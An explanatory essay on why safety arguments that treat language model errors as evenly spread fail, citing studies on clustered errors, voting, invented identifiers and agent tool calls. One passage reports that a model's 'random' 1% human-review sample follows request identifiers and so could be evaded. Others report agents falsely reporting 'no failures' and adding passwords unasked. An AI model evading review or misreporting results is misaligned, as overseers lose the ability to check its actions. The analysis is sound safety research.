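# Safety arguments that assume language model errors are random

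## The argument and its hidden assumption

A safety argument is a chain of claims and evidence for the conclusion that a system's risk of harm is acceptably low. In several industries, engineers write the argument out as a formal document called a safety case. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). AI developers were late to adopt them, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases rely on tests at the point of deployment and include too little about hazards over the rest of the system's life.

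A safety argument about a language model has to account for mistakes, since nobody can promise that the model will make none. One common approach relies on the number of possible outputs. For example, people argue that a model will sometimes write a wrong account number, but there are so many possible numbers that a wrong one will almost certainly match no account. They reason the same way about majority votes (wrong answers will scatter and lose to the right one) and tests (a guess will almost never pass). This reasoning works if mistakes are spread roughly evenly over everything the model could have written. That condition is easy to leave unstated, and language models' mistakes often don't meet it.

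A language model writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a few digits. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. The output is therefore random in the sense that it is drawn by chance, but some outputs are much more likely than others, because training strongly favors text that resembles what people write.

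### Where a wrong output lands

Four terms make the counting step precise. The *output space* is the set of all outputs the model could give at one point, such as every eight-digit number. The *valid set* contains the outputs in that space that the next component will accept and act on, intended or not. The *error distribution* gives the probability of each wrong output when the model errs. The *hit rate* is the probability that a wrong output falls in the valid set.

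Write Y for the output space, V for the valid set and e(y) for the probability of the wrong output y once the model has erred. Then

hit rate = Σ e(y), summed over the wrong outputs y in V.

Under the *even-spread assumption* every wrong output is about equally likely. Each term is then about 1/|Y|, and the sum shrinks to

hit rate ≈ |V| / |Y|,

the size of the valid set divided by the size of the output space. (Strictly, the intended output should come out of both counts, which makes no difference when the sets are large.) The attraction of the second formula is that it needs no data about the model. Anyone who knows the number format and the size of the database can work it out.

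An invented example shows how far apart the two formulas can be. A shop's AI assistant changes and cancels orders by number. Order numbers have eight digits, so there are 100 million of them, and 50,000 orders are live. If wrong numbers are spread evenly, one in 2,000 will match a live order. Suppose the model gets the number wrong 10,000 times in a year. The shop should then expect 5 actions on the wrong order, which it may well accept. Now suppose that in 30% of the errors, the model repeats another customer's live order number from its context (the text in front of it). All 3,000 of those errors affect the wrong order, and the remaining 7,000, if spread evenly, add 3 or 4 more. The shop should now expect at least 3,000 wrong-order actions, 600 times the first figure, even though the number format, the database and the count of errors haven't changed.

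The counting argument depends heavily on what the valid set includes. In one trial in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent (a model that acts through software tools) put a change number in a field that required a service name. The tool rejected the call, so the error was outside the valid set. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a worse outcome. An agent in a manufacturing system made up a plausible identifier for a bonding station, the query returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station had no failures. The identifier matched no real station, as the counting argument predicts. The agent still produced a false report because the query tool's valid set was larger than the list of real stations, so the tool accepted the unknown identifier and returned an empty result.

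The choice of output space matters too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and define a model's error rate as the total probability it puts on the errors. By "valid" they mean correct, whereas in the sense used here a wrong output can be valid, and those are the outputs to worry about. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. All three answers are real dates in the requested format, so a check that the answer is a date would pass every one of them, even though they look scattered. Kalai and colleagues do use evenly spread errors in their mathematics, where they mix true statements with uniformly random false ones and ask how well a model's probabilities tell them apart. They use these errors for comparison and don't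 offer them as a description of what models write.

### Whether errors coincide

The *independence assumption* differs from the even-spread assumption, which concerns where one error lands. Under independence, the failure of one sample, model or check makes another no more likely to fail, so an engineer can multiply their failure rates. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of bad outputs together miss 0.01%. If both miss the same 1%, the second check adds nothing. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption on separately written computer programs in 1986 and rejected it. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) argues that the wisdom of crowds requires errors that are at most weakly correlated, but language models that learned from overlapping text share blind spots.

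Voting arguments often need errors to be both independent and spread across different wrong answers. Self-consistency, for example, samples a model several times and keeps the most common answer. If the model is right more than half the time on a question and the samples are independent, the vote tends towards the right answer as the number of samples grows, even if every error is the same wrong answer. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the right answer wins only if the other 60% is split among several wrong answers, each below 40%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that on multiple-choice questions, if a wrong option is more likely than the right one, accuracy goes to zero as the number of votes grows, even though the votes are independent.

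Real data can satisfy one assumption and violate the other. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyzed 256 answers to each of 500 competition math problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small, old model. Within a given problem, the correlation between one attempt being right and another being right was about 0.0007, so the attempts were nearly independent. Yet the 256 answers amounted to a median of only about 13 effectively different ones. When the problems are pooled, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem also rises to 0.40, because a hard problem is hard on every attempt. That is too high to justify multiplying average error rates, which requires a pooled correlation near zero.

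The same data also show that voting can work without a majority. The right answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it made up more than half of the samples on only 20%. On the other 25%, the vote succeeded because the wrong answers were scattered enough that none was as common as the right one. How much errors scatter depends on the model and the task, so someone has to measure it in each case.

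Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, write that language model mistakes are "more evenly distributed through the knowledge space" than human ones. They mean that the mistakes are spread more evenly across topics, so a model may get an easy question wrong as readily as a calculus question. This doesn't address whether the wrong answers to a given question are also evenly spread, but the same essay reports that models tend to answer with words that were common in training, such as "America" for a question about somewhere more exotic.

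### Measuring concentration

To see how tightly errors bunch, ask one question many times and keep only the wrong answers. Let there be n of them, and let nₐ be the number that give the particular wrong answer a. The *collision index* is

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers a.

This index is the share of pairs of wrong answers that are identical, and it estimates the probability that two separately drawn wrong answers to the question will match. For independent draws, that probability equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the different wrong answers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) uses the same identity for answers in general. If six of ten wrong order numbers are the same, two others match each other, and two are unique, the index is (6×5 + 2×1)/(10×9), or about 0.36. If wrong answers were spread evenly over 100 million numbers, it would be about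 one in 100 million. One divided by the index gives an effective number of different wrong answers, which is a little under 3 for the ten order numbers. Bay and Yearick's figure of 13 comes from the same kind of calculation with the right answers included.

A simpler measure is the largest single probability in the error distribution, estimated at 0.6 from that sample. If the most common wrong answer is in the valid set, the hit rate is at least as large as this probability. The true collision probability always lies between the largest probability and its square.

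The hit rate is different from both. A model that writes 00000000 every time it errs has a collision index of 1 and, provided no order has that number, a hit rate of 0. A model whose errors spread evenly over the 50,000 live orders has a collision index of about 1 in 50,000 and a hit rate of 1. Bunched errors are harmful in voting because identical wrong answers add up. With identifiers, the harm depends on whether the errors match real records, bunched or not.

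Errors cluster considerably on the tasks researchers have studied. On hard finance exam questions, *FinExam-10K* (2026) found that a median 92.3% of the wrong votes from a panel of models went to a single wrong option, compared with 60.5% if guesses were independent and evenly spread. In speech recognition, *HALAS* (2026) found that each system's ten most common phrases accounted for an average of 55% of its hallucinations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both erred on one leaderboard, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

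### Noise, plausible error and an adversary

For some kinds of error, it is reasonable to start by assuming an even spread, and the standard example is data transmission. A checksum is a short value that the sender computes from a message and attaches to it. The receiver recomputes the value and compares the two. In *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) call a message together with its check value a codeword, and say that an undetected error has occurred when a corrupted codeword is still valid. That is a hit in the sense defined above, with the codewords as the valid set and all strings of that length as the output space. With a 32-bit check value, one string in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is a codeword, so evenly scattered corruption goes undetected about that often. A well-chosen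 code does better on the errors that engineers expect, and catches every corruption of up to some number of flipped bits. Koopman and colleagues say that this guarantee can be relied on only if the assumption of random, independent faults matches the errors that occur in operation.

The fault model behind an error check does not always match the errors that occur. *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (Stone and Partridge, 2000) examined two years of Internet traffic and found that 1 in 30,000 packets failed the TCP checksum, even on links where an earlier check, the cyclic redundancy code (CRC), should have caught all but 1 in 4 billion errors. Since most packets contain no error, the expected failure rate per packet was even lower than 1 in 4 billion. The paper identified nearly 100 error patterns, from a variety of sources that the CRC does not detect. Even if the mathematics of a code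 is correct, the code can miss errors from sources that its fault model leaves out.

Someone who alters a message on purpose can defeat a plain checksum by computing the correct check value for the altered message. Engineers address this with a keyed authentication code, whose check value depends on a secret key. A forger without the key can do little better than guess the value, whichever message they choose. Because the randomness comes from a key the defender controls, the guarantee no longer needs an assumption about the error distribution. However, Partridge, in a mailing-list thread on "how better protocols could solve those problems better", points out that a good error checksum catches all of the most common errors, while security checksums are worse at catching them and require more computation.

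Language models mostly produce something in between, the *plausible error*: a wrong output that resembles a right one because it is frequent, memorized, well formed or present in the context. Nobody picked it to do harm, so treating every error as an attack overstates the risk. But whatever makes an output resemble a right one also tends to pull it towards the valid set, and |V|/|Y| can then be far too low. No formula supplies the right figure in advance. Nor would a check digit on the order number have saved the invented shop, since a number that the model copies whole brings its correct check digit along. It would bring a correct authentication code along too. (A system that deliberately chose outputs to get past a check would count as an adversary, and no error statistics would bound what it did.)

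### What the error rate leaves open

The expected number of wrong actions is the number of outputs times the error rate times the hit rate. Ordinary testing measures the error rate. If the shop's assistant handles a million requests a year and produces 10,000 wrong numbers, its error rate is 1%, both in the version with 5 wrong-order actions and in the version with 3,000. To get from 3,000 to 5 through accuracy alone, the developers would have to cut the error rate by a factor of 600, to below 0.002%.

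Test logs often record only whether each answer was right, not whether the wrong answers agree. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) take 20 stored answers to one question, 8 of them correct and identical, then draw nine at random and choose the most common answer. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, the right answer needs five of the nine votes and wins 20.5% of the time. If the 12 are all different, two votes are enough and the right answer wins 97.8% of the time. Both cases produce the same record of right and wrong. Gui and colleagues prove that these are the extremes, so the range cannot be narrowed using such a log alone. Their example has a high error rate, but a log of this kind also omits whether the wrong answers agree when the error rate is 1%.

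The hit rate may also rise as the error rate falls, because a better model may lose its absurd and malformed mistakes first, leaving a larger share of plausible ones. The evidence on how errors change with capability is mixed. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, the tendency to pick one specific wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to pick inconsistently. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In every frontier model tested, errors grew more inconsistent the longer the model reasoned. This is evidence that models don't always repeat the same mistake. It is weaker evidence that their errors are spread evenly, because a model that switches between three other customers' order numbers is also inconsistent,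 and each of its errors hits a live order.

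## Why model errors land on plausible outputs

In the invented shop, most of the damage came from wrong order numbers that belonged to other customers. How often a real system makes this kind of error depends on how the model distributes probability among wrong answers. Much of that probability is on answers that look right, partly because of how models are trained.

### What training rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which raises the probability it gives to passages in a large corpus and leaves less for everything else. No model can store every passage, so it also has to learn regularities, such as what a date looks like or which words appear in thesis titles. Those regularities still shape the output when the model lacks the fact it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. All three invented a title in the right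 field, and ChatGPT also gave the right university and missed the year by one.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a model trained this way makes errors. The proof compares writing correct text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is correct. In this task, which they call Is-It-Valid, a classifier sees one string at a time. Half the strings come from the training distribution, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do the classifying. If E is the set of plausible errors and |E| its size, the classifier accepts a string when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Then

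err ≥ 2m − |C|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, m is the share of strings that the classifier gets wrong, and C is the set of correct strings. (The paper calls this set V, but here V already stands for the outputs that the next component accepts.) The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted strings and the total that the training distribution gives them.

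The proof is short, because the classifier can go wrong in only two ways:

- It accepts an error. The model must have given that error more than 1/|E|, so the share of errors that the classifier accepts is at most the probability that the model puts on them.
- It rejects a correct string. Apart from δ, the model gives the rejected strings as much total probability as the training distribution does. Part of that probability lies on rejected errors. The rest lies on rejected correct strings, which have at most 1/|E| each and so at most |C|/|E| together.

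Each kind of string makes up half the test, so the two shares add up to 2m. The probabilities on accepted and rejected errors add up to err, and rearranging gives the bound.

The term |C|/|E| accounts for correct text that the model rates too low for the classifier to accept. A birthday question has two acceptable answers (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the term is about 0.005. Although it looks like the counting argument's |V|/|Y|, it isn't the chance that a wrong date will pass a check.

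For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound implies that if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (one that has had only this first stage of training) should get at least about 20% of them wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, proved a version of the bound without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

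None of this shows which wrong outputs the model produces. The uniformly random errors are used only as test examples, and the bound depends only on the total of the model's own errors. Suppose birthdays follow no pattern and a model knows nothing about a large group of people. It will be wrong about 364 times in 365 whether it spreads its guesses over all 365 dates or answers 1 January for everyone.

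Calibration gives some reason to expect a model's errors to be spread out. A model that always answers 1 January is far too confident in that date, and further training on prediction would correct this. So a base model that knew nothing about a birthday should spread its guesses fairly evenly, but over 365 plausible dates rather than all strings. Real identifiers also tend to have patterns that a model can learn. And, as Kalai and colleagues note, models may lose their calibration in later training, when developers turn the base model into an assistant.

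Grading also encourages guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this keeps models guessing. Abstaining is usually harmless because "I don't know" can't match an order number, for example, while a guess comes in the requested format and might match a real order.

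### Likely outputs and remembered answers

Language models do better when the right answer is a likely sequence of words. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely, although the decoding procedure was the same. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures are of historical interest. It would make sense for failed decodings to drift towards likelier text, but the figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether this happens.

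The wrong tokens provide more direct evidence. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) traces errors in a model's written reasoning to the kind of memorized pattern that influenced them most. For OLMo 7B Instruct, a small open model, short-range patterns (familiar continuations of the last few words) were the main influence on 57% of the wrong tokens in applied math problems. Two longer-range sources accounted for 24% and 19%. On rarer versions of the problems, the short-range share fell to 42% but was still the largest.

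A model can also err by repeating a whole familiar answer. Researchers test for this by changing a well-known problem so that its usual answer is wrong. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants. Most of the errors were either stock solutions that no longer fitted or needlessly elaborate reasoning.

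Other studies find the same thing with different material:

- In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models gave the classic answer "switch" to a probability puzzle that the researchers had altered so that switching was wrong.
- *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) used questions that look like riddles but have plain, literal answers. Eight of nine models kept looking for an inventive answer on more than a third of them. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro.
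- *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models worked examples of the new rules. Models still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain, and weaker models did so more.
- Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked models that process images to count things in altered versions of familiar pictures, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. Average accuracy was 17%. Removing the background raised it by 21 points, which suggests that familiar surroundings had triggered the familiar answer.

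These studies mostly use famous material, chosen because it has a strong familiar answer. *MemoReason* (2026) measured how often wrong answers match the familiar one, and found a much weaker effect. The researchers changed the numbers and dates in factual documents, kept the familiar names, and asked questions whose answers had changed. For each question, they calculated the share of failures that reproduced the original fact. Across four models, this share averaged only 1.95% to 3.22% on reasoning questions. Questions with no failures count as zero, which lowers the average, but the result is still good evidence that memorized answers don't account for most errors when the model is given the right information.

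Even a few percent can matter to a safety argument. If 2% of the shop's 10,000 wrong order numbers matched live orders, the model would act on the wrong order 200 times a year, compared with 5 under the counting argument. Memorization could produce that many matches only if the training data included live order numbers, which seems unlikely for a shop's private order book. Public identifiers, such as case citations and software package names, are much more likely to be in the training data.

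### Values already in the prompt

Private numbers can also reach the output through the prompt. In ordinary text, a number that has appeared once is far more likely to appear again than any particular number that hasn't. Invoices repeat the invoice number, and emails quote earlier emails. Copying from the context is therefore a good strategy for predicting text, and it is usually what the user wants. It fails when the context contains several values of the same kind and the model copies the wrong one. An agent may also put a real value in the wrong field, like the one that entered a change number in the field for a service name.

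Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, reversed math problems so that the original answer became part of the question. For instance, a problem asking how many pencils are in 3 boxes of 4 becomes one that says there are 12 pencils in 3 boxes and asks how many are in each. Models sometimes gave the original answer, which in this example would be 12. Zhao and colleagues call this memorization-like behavior, but the models could also have copied the number from the prompt. It can be hard to tell which happened, but in either case the wrong answer is a number that already had a role in the problem.

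Irrelevant material in the prompt can also cause errors that don't look random. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered graduate economics problems five times each. Among answers given without an explanation, adding a red herring to the problem cut accuracy from 55% to 44%. Consistency, which is 1 when all five answers are the same, stayed at about 0.86, though it should have fallen if the red herring had merely confused the models. The extra errors were therefore roughly as repeatable as the right answers they replaced. These figures don't show whether the models used the red herring's numbers, so they are stronger evidence that it drew answers toward the same errors than that the models copied from it.

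### Choices that should be arbitrary

In all these cases, something in the question or in memory favors a particular wrong answer. Models' replies can also cluster when any answer will do. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word replies. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. Oak made up 95% of the replies for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

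These aren't errors, since an oak is a tree. They show where the probability goes when the question doesn't decide the matter, which is also the position of a model that has to fill in a value it doesn't know. Several of Parikh's other findings bear on that case:

- When models avoided the most common answer, they mostly agreed on the next one. Among condiments other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard.
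- Asking for something unusual didn't restore the spread. In an earlier round with 44 models, 44% of the "unusual" fruits were durian.
- People were less uniform. In 20 categories with comparable data from US students, the top answer took 36% of people's first responses and 69% of the models' answers. (The students listed as many examples as they could, so the two tests weren't identical.)
- Some categories were much more open. The most common virtue, honesty, took only 23%.

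Word frequency explains little of the models' agreement. The answer models gave most often was also the one with the highest word frequency in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, that answer would have averaged 12% of the replies, but it averaged 63%. So an engineer can't find a model's likely default by looking up the most common word.

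Training after the base model stage makes a large difference to how often a model gives the most popular answer. Parikh followed one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its published training stages. The base model gave the most popular answer 23% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of good responses, raised this to 54%, and later stages changed it little. Part of the increase came from learning to answer the question at all. The base model already ranked the popular answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

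Each model also has stable habits of its own. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, using one answer to each of 40 such questions. A model that avoids the common default may have a less common one, so an unusual answer isn't evidence that the model is choosing evenly among the options.

Passwords are a harder test because they are supposed to be unpredictable. For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. It got only 30 different passwords. One appeared 18 times, and three others appeared twice each. The collision index for all 50 is (18×17 + 3×2)/(50×49), or about 0.13, which corresponds to about 8 effectively different passwords.

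Each of these passwords looks strong by itself. Password-strength calculators such as the one in KeePass rated one example at about 100 bits, meaning that an attacker would need around 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. That rating relies on the same counting argument, with possible characters in place of possible order numbers. Irregular measured how unevenly the model used characters at each position and estimated about 27 bits. That estimate is still too high because it treats the positions as if they varied independently. The same complete password came back 36% of the time, so an attacker who tried it first would often need only one guess.

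Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, didn't solve the problem. At the highest value available for Claude, two of ten passwords were still the one it produced most often. Models can write code that calls a proper random number generator, but Irregular found that coding agents sometimes made up the password themselves, including in configuration files where the developer hadn't asked for one.

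Arbitrary choices can also depend on details of the prompt unrelated to the task. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put agents in groups of four. Each agent was a separate call to the same model and couldn't communicate with the others. Each decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group's loss was the squared difference between the share taking part and one third. The prompt didn't ask for random choices, but it included a random identifier, a long number with no stated purpose.

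GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often behaved as if they were using the identifier as a random number, taking part when it fell in the lowest third of its range. When each agent had a different random identifier, the group's loss was close to what independent choices would give. When all four agents saw the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, compared with 19% and 22% if they had chosen independently. Both models still took part at about the usual rate on average, so an engineer who checked only that rate would have missed the problem. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently reduced the agreement to 61% and 69%, still well above what independent choices would give.

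In another experiment, closer to a real safeguard, Ezaki and colleagues told models to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. In one batch of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol picked 17. All 17 were among the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the range, so anyone who knew this and could choose an identifier could avoid review.

The effect isn't universal. GPT-6 Luna's groups agreed unanimously only 33% of the time under a shared identifier, and 21 of the study's 89 advance predictions failed. But separate calls to a model that does follow such a rule aren't independent, however random the sampling is.

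### Inconsistent errors can still be concentrated

The main evidence on the other side comes from Hägele and colleagues, who found that models become more inconsistent as they reason longer. Even among answers to the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were considerably more inconsistent than those with less, with similar accuracy, so the effect isn't only due to harder questions needing more reasoning. Software agents showed the same pattern when they took more actions on the same task. On an open-ended question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

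These results don't establish that errors are spread evenly, because the measure also counts switching between right and wrong answers as variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. One of the several versions they calculated uses the Brier score, a squared distance between the model's answer and the right one. In that version, the variance of a single sampled answer is one minus the probability that two samples match. The table applies this version to four invented models that each answer one question with an eight-digit number.

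| How the model answers | Error-incoherence | Collision index of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong number | 0.90 | 1 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise spread over 100 million numbers | 0.95 | about 1 in 100 million |
| Always wrong, split equally among three numbers | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always wrong, spread over 100 million numbers | 0.50 | about 1 in 100 million |

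When the model in the first row errs, it always gives the same wrong answer, yet its error-incoherence is 0.90. Most of its error counts as variance because the mistake departs from its usual answer, which is right. A model whose mistakes are spread over 100 million numbers scores only slightly higher, at 0.95. Error-incoherence therefore barely distinguishes the two models, though the difference between them is crucial to a counting argument.

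Much of the study's data also comes from multiple-choice questions, where a model can only switch among the listed options. Models can also switch among just a few answers on open questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1, but a developer would be wrong to treat the errors as spread over all the numbers the model could have written.

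Evidence that seems to show errors concentrating on a few outputs can also mislead. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) collects studies showing that failures fall into a few recurring categories. In one study, two Python error types made up 86% of the failures of 14 models on a set of programming problems. But one of the two, AssertionError, only means that a check in the code failed. Two programs can fail the same check with completely different outputs, so having few error types doesn't mean the models produced few distinct wrong values.

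## Invented identifiers that turn out to be real

Developers who let a model act through tools can use the counting argument to conclude that wrong identifiers are harmless. An agent has to supply an identifier to refund an order, open a patient's file or install a software package. They reason that a made-up identifier will match nothing, so the tool will return an error and the agent will try again, losing only a little time.

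An agent that invents an identifier may not get an error. The identifier may be real but belong to a different record. If it matches nothing, the tool may simply return an empty result. On public registries, where anyone can claim an unused name, someone can also register the invented name after the model has written it.

### How rare valid identifiers are

For some kinds of identifier, valid values are as rare as the argument requires. Ezaki and colleagues also surveyed the identifiers that tool interfaces show to agents and found that some include a random part, such as the version 4 UUID, a 128-bit label with 122 random bits. In a system with a billion valid UUIDs, a made-up one has a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁷ of matching any of them, even if the model keeps making up the same few. The system generates valid UUIDs at random, independently of what the model tends to write, so the expected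 hit rate is the number of valid UUIDs divided by the number of possible ones, |V|/|Y|, whatever the error distribution. The argument therefore holds without assuming that errors are spread evenly. It applies only when the model makes the identifier up, because a UUID copied from another record in the model's context is valid every time.

Many other identifiers aren't random. Ezaki and colleagues also list counters, such as ticket and issue numbers, and identifiers built from their creation time. If the invented shop numbers its orders in sequence, its 50,000 live orders may form one unbroken block. Changing one of the last three digits of a live order number will then almost always give another live number, even though only one in 2,000 possible numbers is live.

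Three letters allow only 17,576 airport codes, and airports use thousands of them, so a wrong code may be a real one. In tests of voice agents, *EVA-Bench* (2026) found that one speech system consistently read out LAX, the code for Los Angeles, as LEX, the code for Lexington, Kentucky. Another system read the policy number PDZP6L as PBZP6L. Some mistakes stayed the same over two or three turns, so a caller who asked to hear the code again might not have caught them. A simple format check would catch mistakes that changed the code's length, such as reading out only nine digits of a ten-digit number. These are individual examples and don't show how often such mistakes happen. They also concern what a caller hears, and the agent may still send the correct code to the database.

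### One real record in place of another

Hogkinson, in *When AI Acts on the Wrong Identity*, gives the example of an automated system that isolates a computer after detecting malware on it. If the model writes the identifier of a different computer, the system isolates a clean computer and leaves the infected one connected, while the logs record a successful response.

The logs correctly show that the identifier exists, that the agent has permission to isolate computers, and that the command ran. To detect the error, a later component would have to compare the identifier with the computer in the original alert, but it may have only the identifier that the model wrote. Identifiers that match nothing are much easier to find because they cause "not found" errors. A team that estimates its agent's mistakes from those errors will miss every case where an invented identifier belongs to a real computer.

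Hogkinson, a security researcher at Cisco, gives no figures for how often substitutions happen. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, provides some indirect evidence from agents run on simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. A program compared each run with the tool calls that the task required. Six of the models each had 306 ordinary runs that the program could check. One, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ran no tool in 94% of its runs, so it had little chance to get an argument wrong. For the other five, the published pass rates imply that the agent called all the right tools but got an argument wrong in at least 1% to 4% of runs, depending on the model. These wrong arguments include dates and times as well as identifiers, and all five models, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, are out of date, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often a current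 agent would name the wrong record.

Gurram's main experiment measured what happens after such an error. Each of seven models did the same task twice. In one run, the test software changed an argument in the first tool call after the model had written it. It might replace London with Manchester, one patient's identifier with another's, or a date with one 180 days away. The new value always had the right format. The model then saw the result of the altered call and could repeat the call if it noticed the problem.

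The agents usually didn't recover from an altered tool argument. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% without the alteration to 74.5% with it. The first figure is so high partly because some of the models often answered without running any tool, and in those runs there was no call for the alteration to affect. In the 376 pairs where all the agent's calls in the altered run passed the format check, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents answered 277 of those 376 tasks correctly without the alteration but got 186 of the 277 (67%) wrong with it, so they recovered from a well-formed wrong argument only about a third of the time. This smaller group is less reliable as a measure of cause and effect, because which pairs it includes depends on what the agents did after the alteration.

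Gurram also had three models judge the same answers, and their majority verdict showed a rise of only 2.5 percentage points. The judges compared each answer with a short description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", that didn't contain the correct values, so they couldn't tell whether a temperature came from the right city. An organization that reviews its agents' work by asking whether each answer looks appropriate for the request would have the same problem.

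How a system numbers its records affects how many of these errors stay hidden. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) had models arrange records in JSON, a text format for structured data, with packages listed inside shipments and shipments inside orders. In the original data, the same identifier could appear under more than one parent, and models put some records at wrong locations that really existed. When every identifier was unique, this happened far less often for all three models, but they produced hardly more fully correct outputs. They still left records out or put them at locations that didn't exist, which now included wrong combinations of identifiers. Unique identifiers seem to have reduced how often errors matched real locations much more than they reduced errors overall. This helps because a program can detect a location that doesn't exist, but it doesn't help if the agent copies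 the whole location of another record.

### When the tool accepts an identifier that matches nothing

The factory agent that made up a bonding station's identifier searched for BOND-1, when the real identifier was S4. The search returned an empty list, and the agent reported that the station had no failures. According to *The Semantic Training Gap*, the station had the highest rate of quality problems on its line that week. A search for a real station with no failures would also return an empty list, so the agent couldn't distinguish the two cases from the result alone.

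That case came up during development. The paper also reports a later controlled test of one model, Qwen3-32B, on simulated data from six industries. The model answered 72 ordinary questions, such as what the top failure modes were at the bonding station. Each question called for one tool, and the tools accepted any text as an identifier. The model made up 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%). Most of the invented ones look like names an engineer might choose, such as TABLET-PRESS-1 or SMT-LINE-1. The rate was similar across the industries, from 33% in warehousing to 50% in pharmaceuticals and in food and drink.

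According to the paper's text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned empty results, which the agent took to mean that there was no data or no problem, and the other 4 caused database errors. That would mean 87% of the inventions failed silently, but the share is uncertain because the paper's table of results lists 27 empty results separately from the 31 inventions. In both the text and the table, only 14 of the 72 calls worked. According to the paper, 3 of those 14 still used "the right value for the wrong template", where a template is the set of codes for one industry. The same code can be valid in several industries and mean different things. For example, S4 is the bonding station in the aerospace factory and the tablet press in the pharmaceutical one.

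The 43% figure comes from questions that used everyday names. The model could only guess the real codes because it wasn't given them. When the researchers gave it a list of permitted codes with their meanings, it made up none and got all 72 calls right. The 43% figure is most relevant to systems where a tool requires an internal code that the agent can't look up.

Coding agents that invent an identifier get an error message more often than they hit a real one. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a system in which a model fixes bugs in Python projects. They confirmed that 9,595 of the 120,801 tool calls (7.9%) relied on something untrue about the project or the tools. They call these hallucinated tool calls and sort them by what the agent wrongly assumed.

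| What the agent wrongly assumed | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A file, folder or path was where it said | 4,157 | 43.3% |
| A Python module, package or function was available | 4,023 | 41.9% |
| A tool took certain arguments, or the editor was in a certain state | 1,411 | 14.7% |
| A software version or dependency was in place | 4 | 0.04% |

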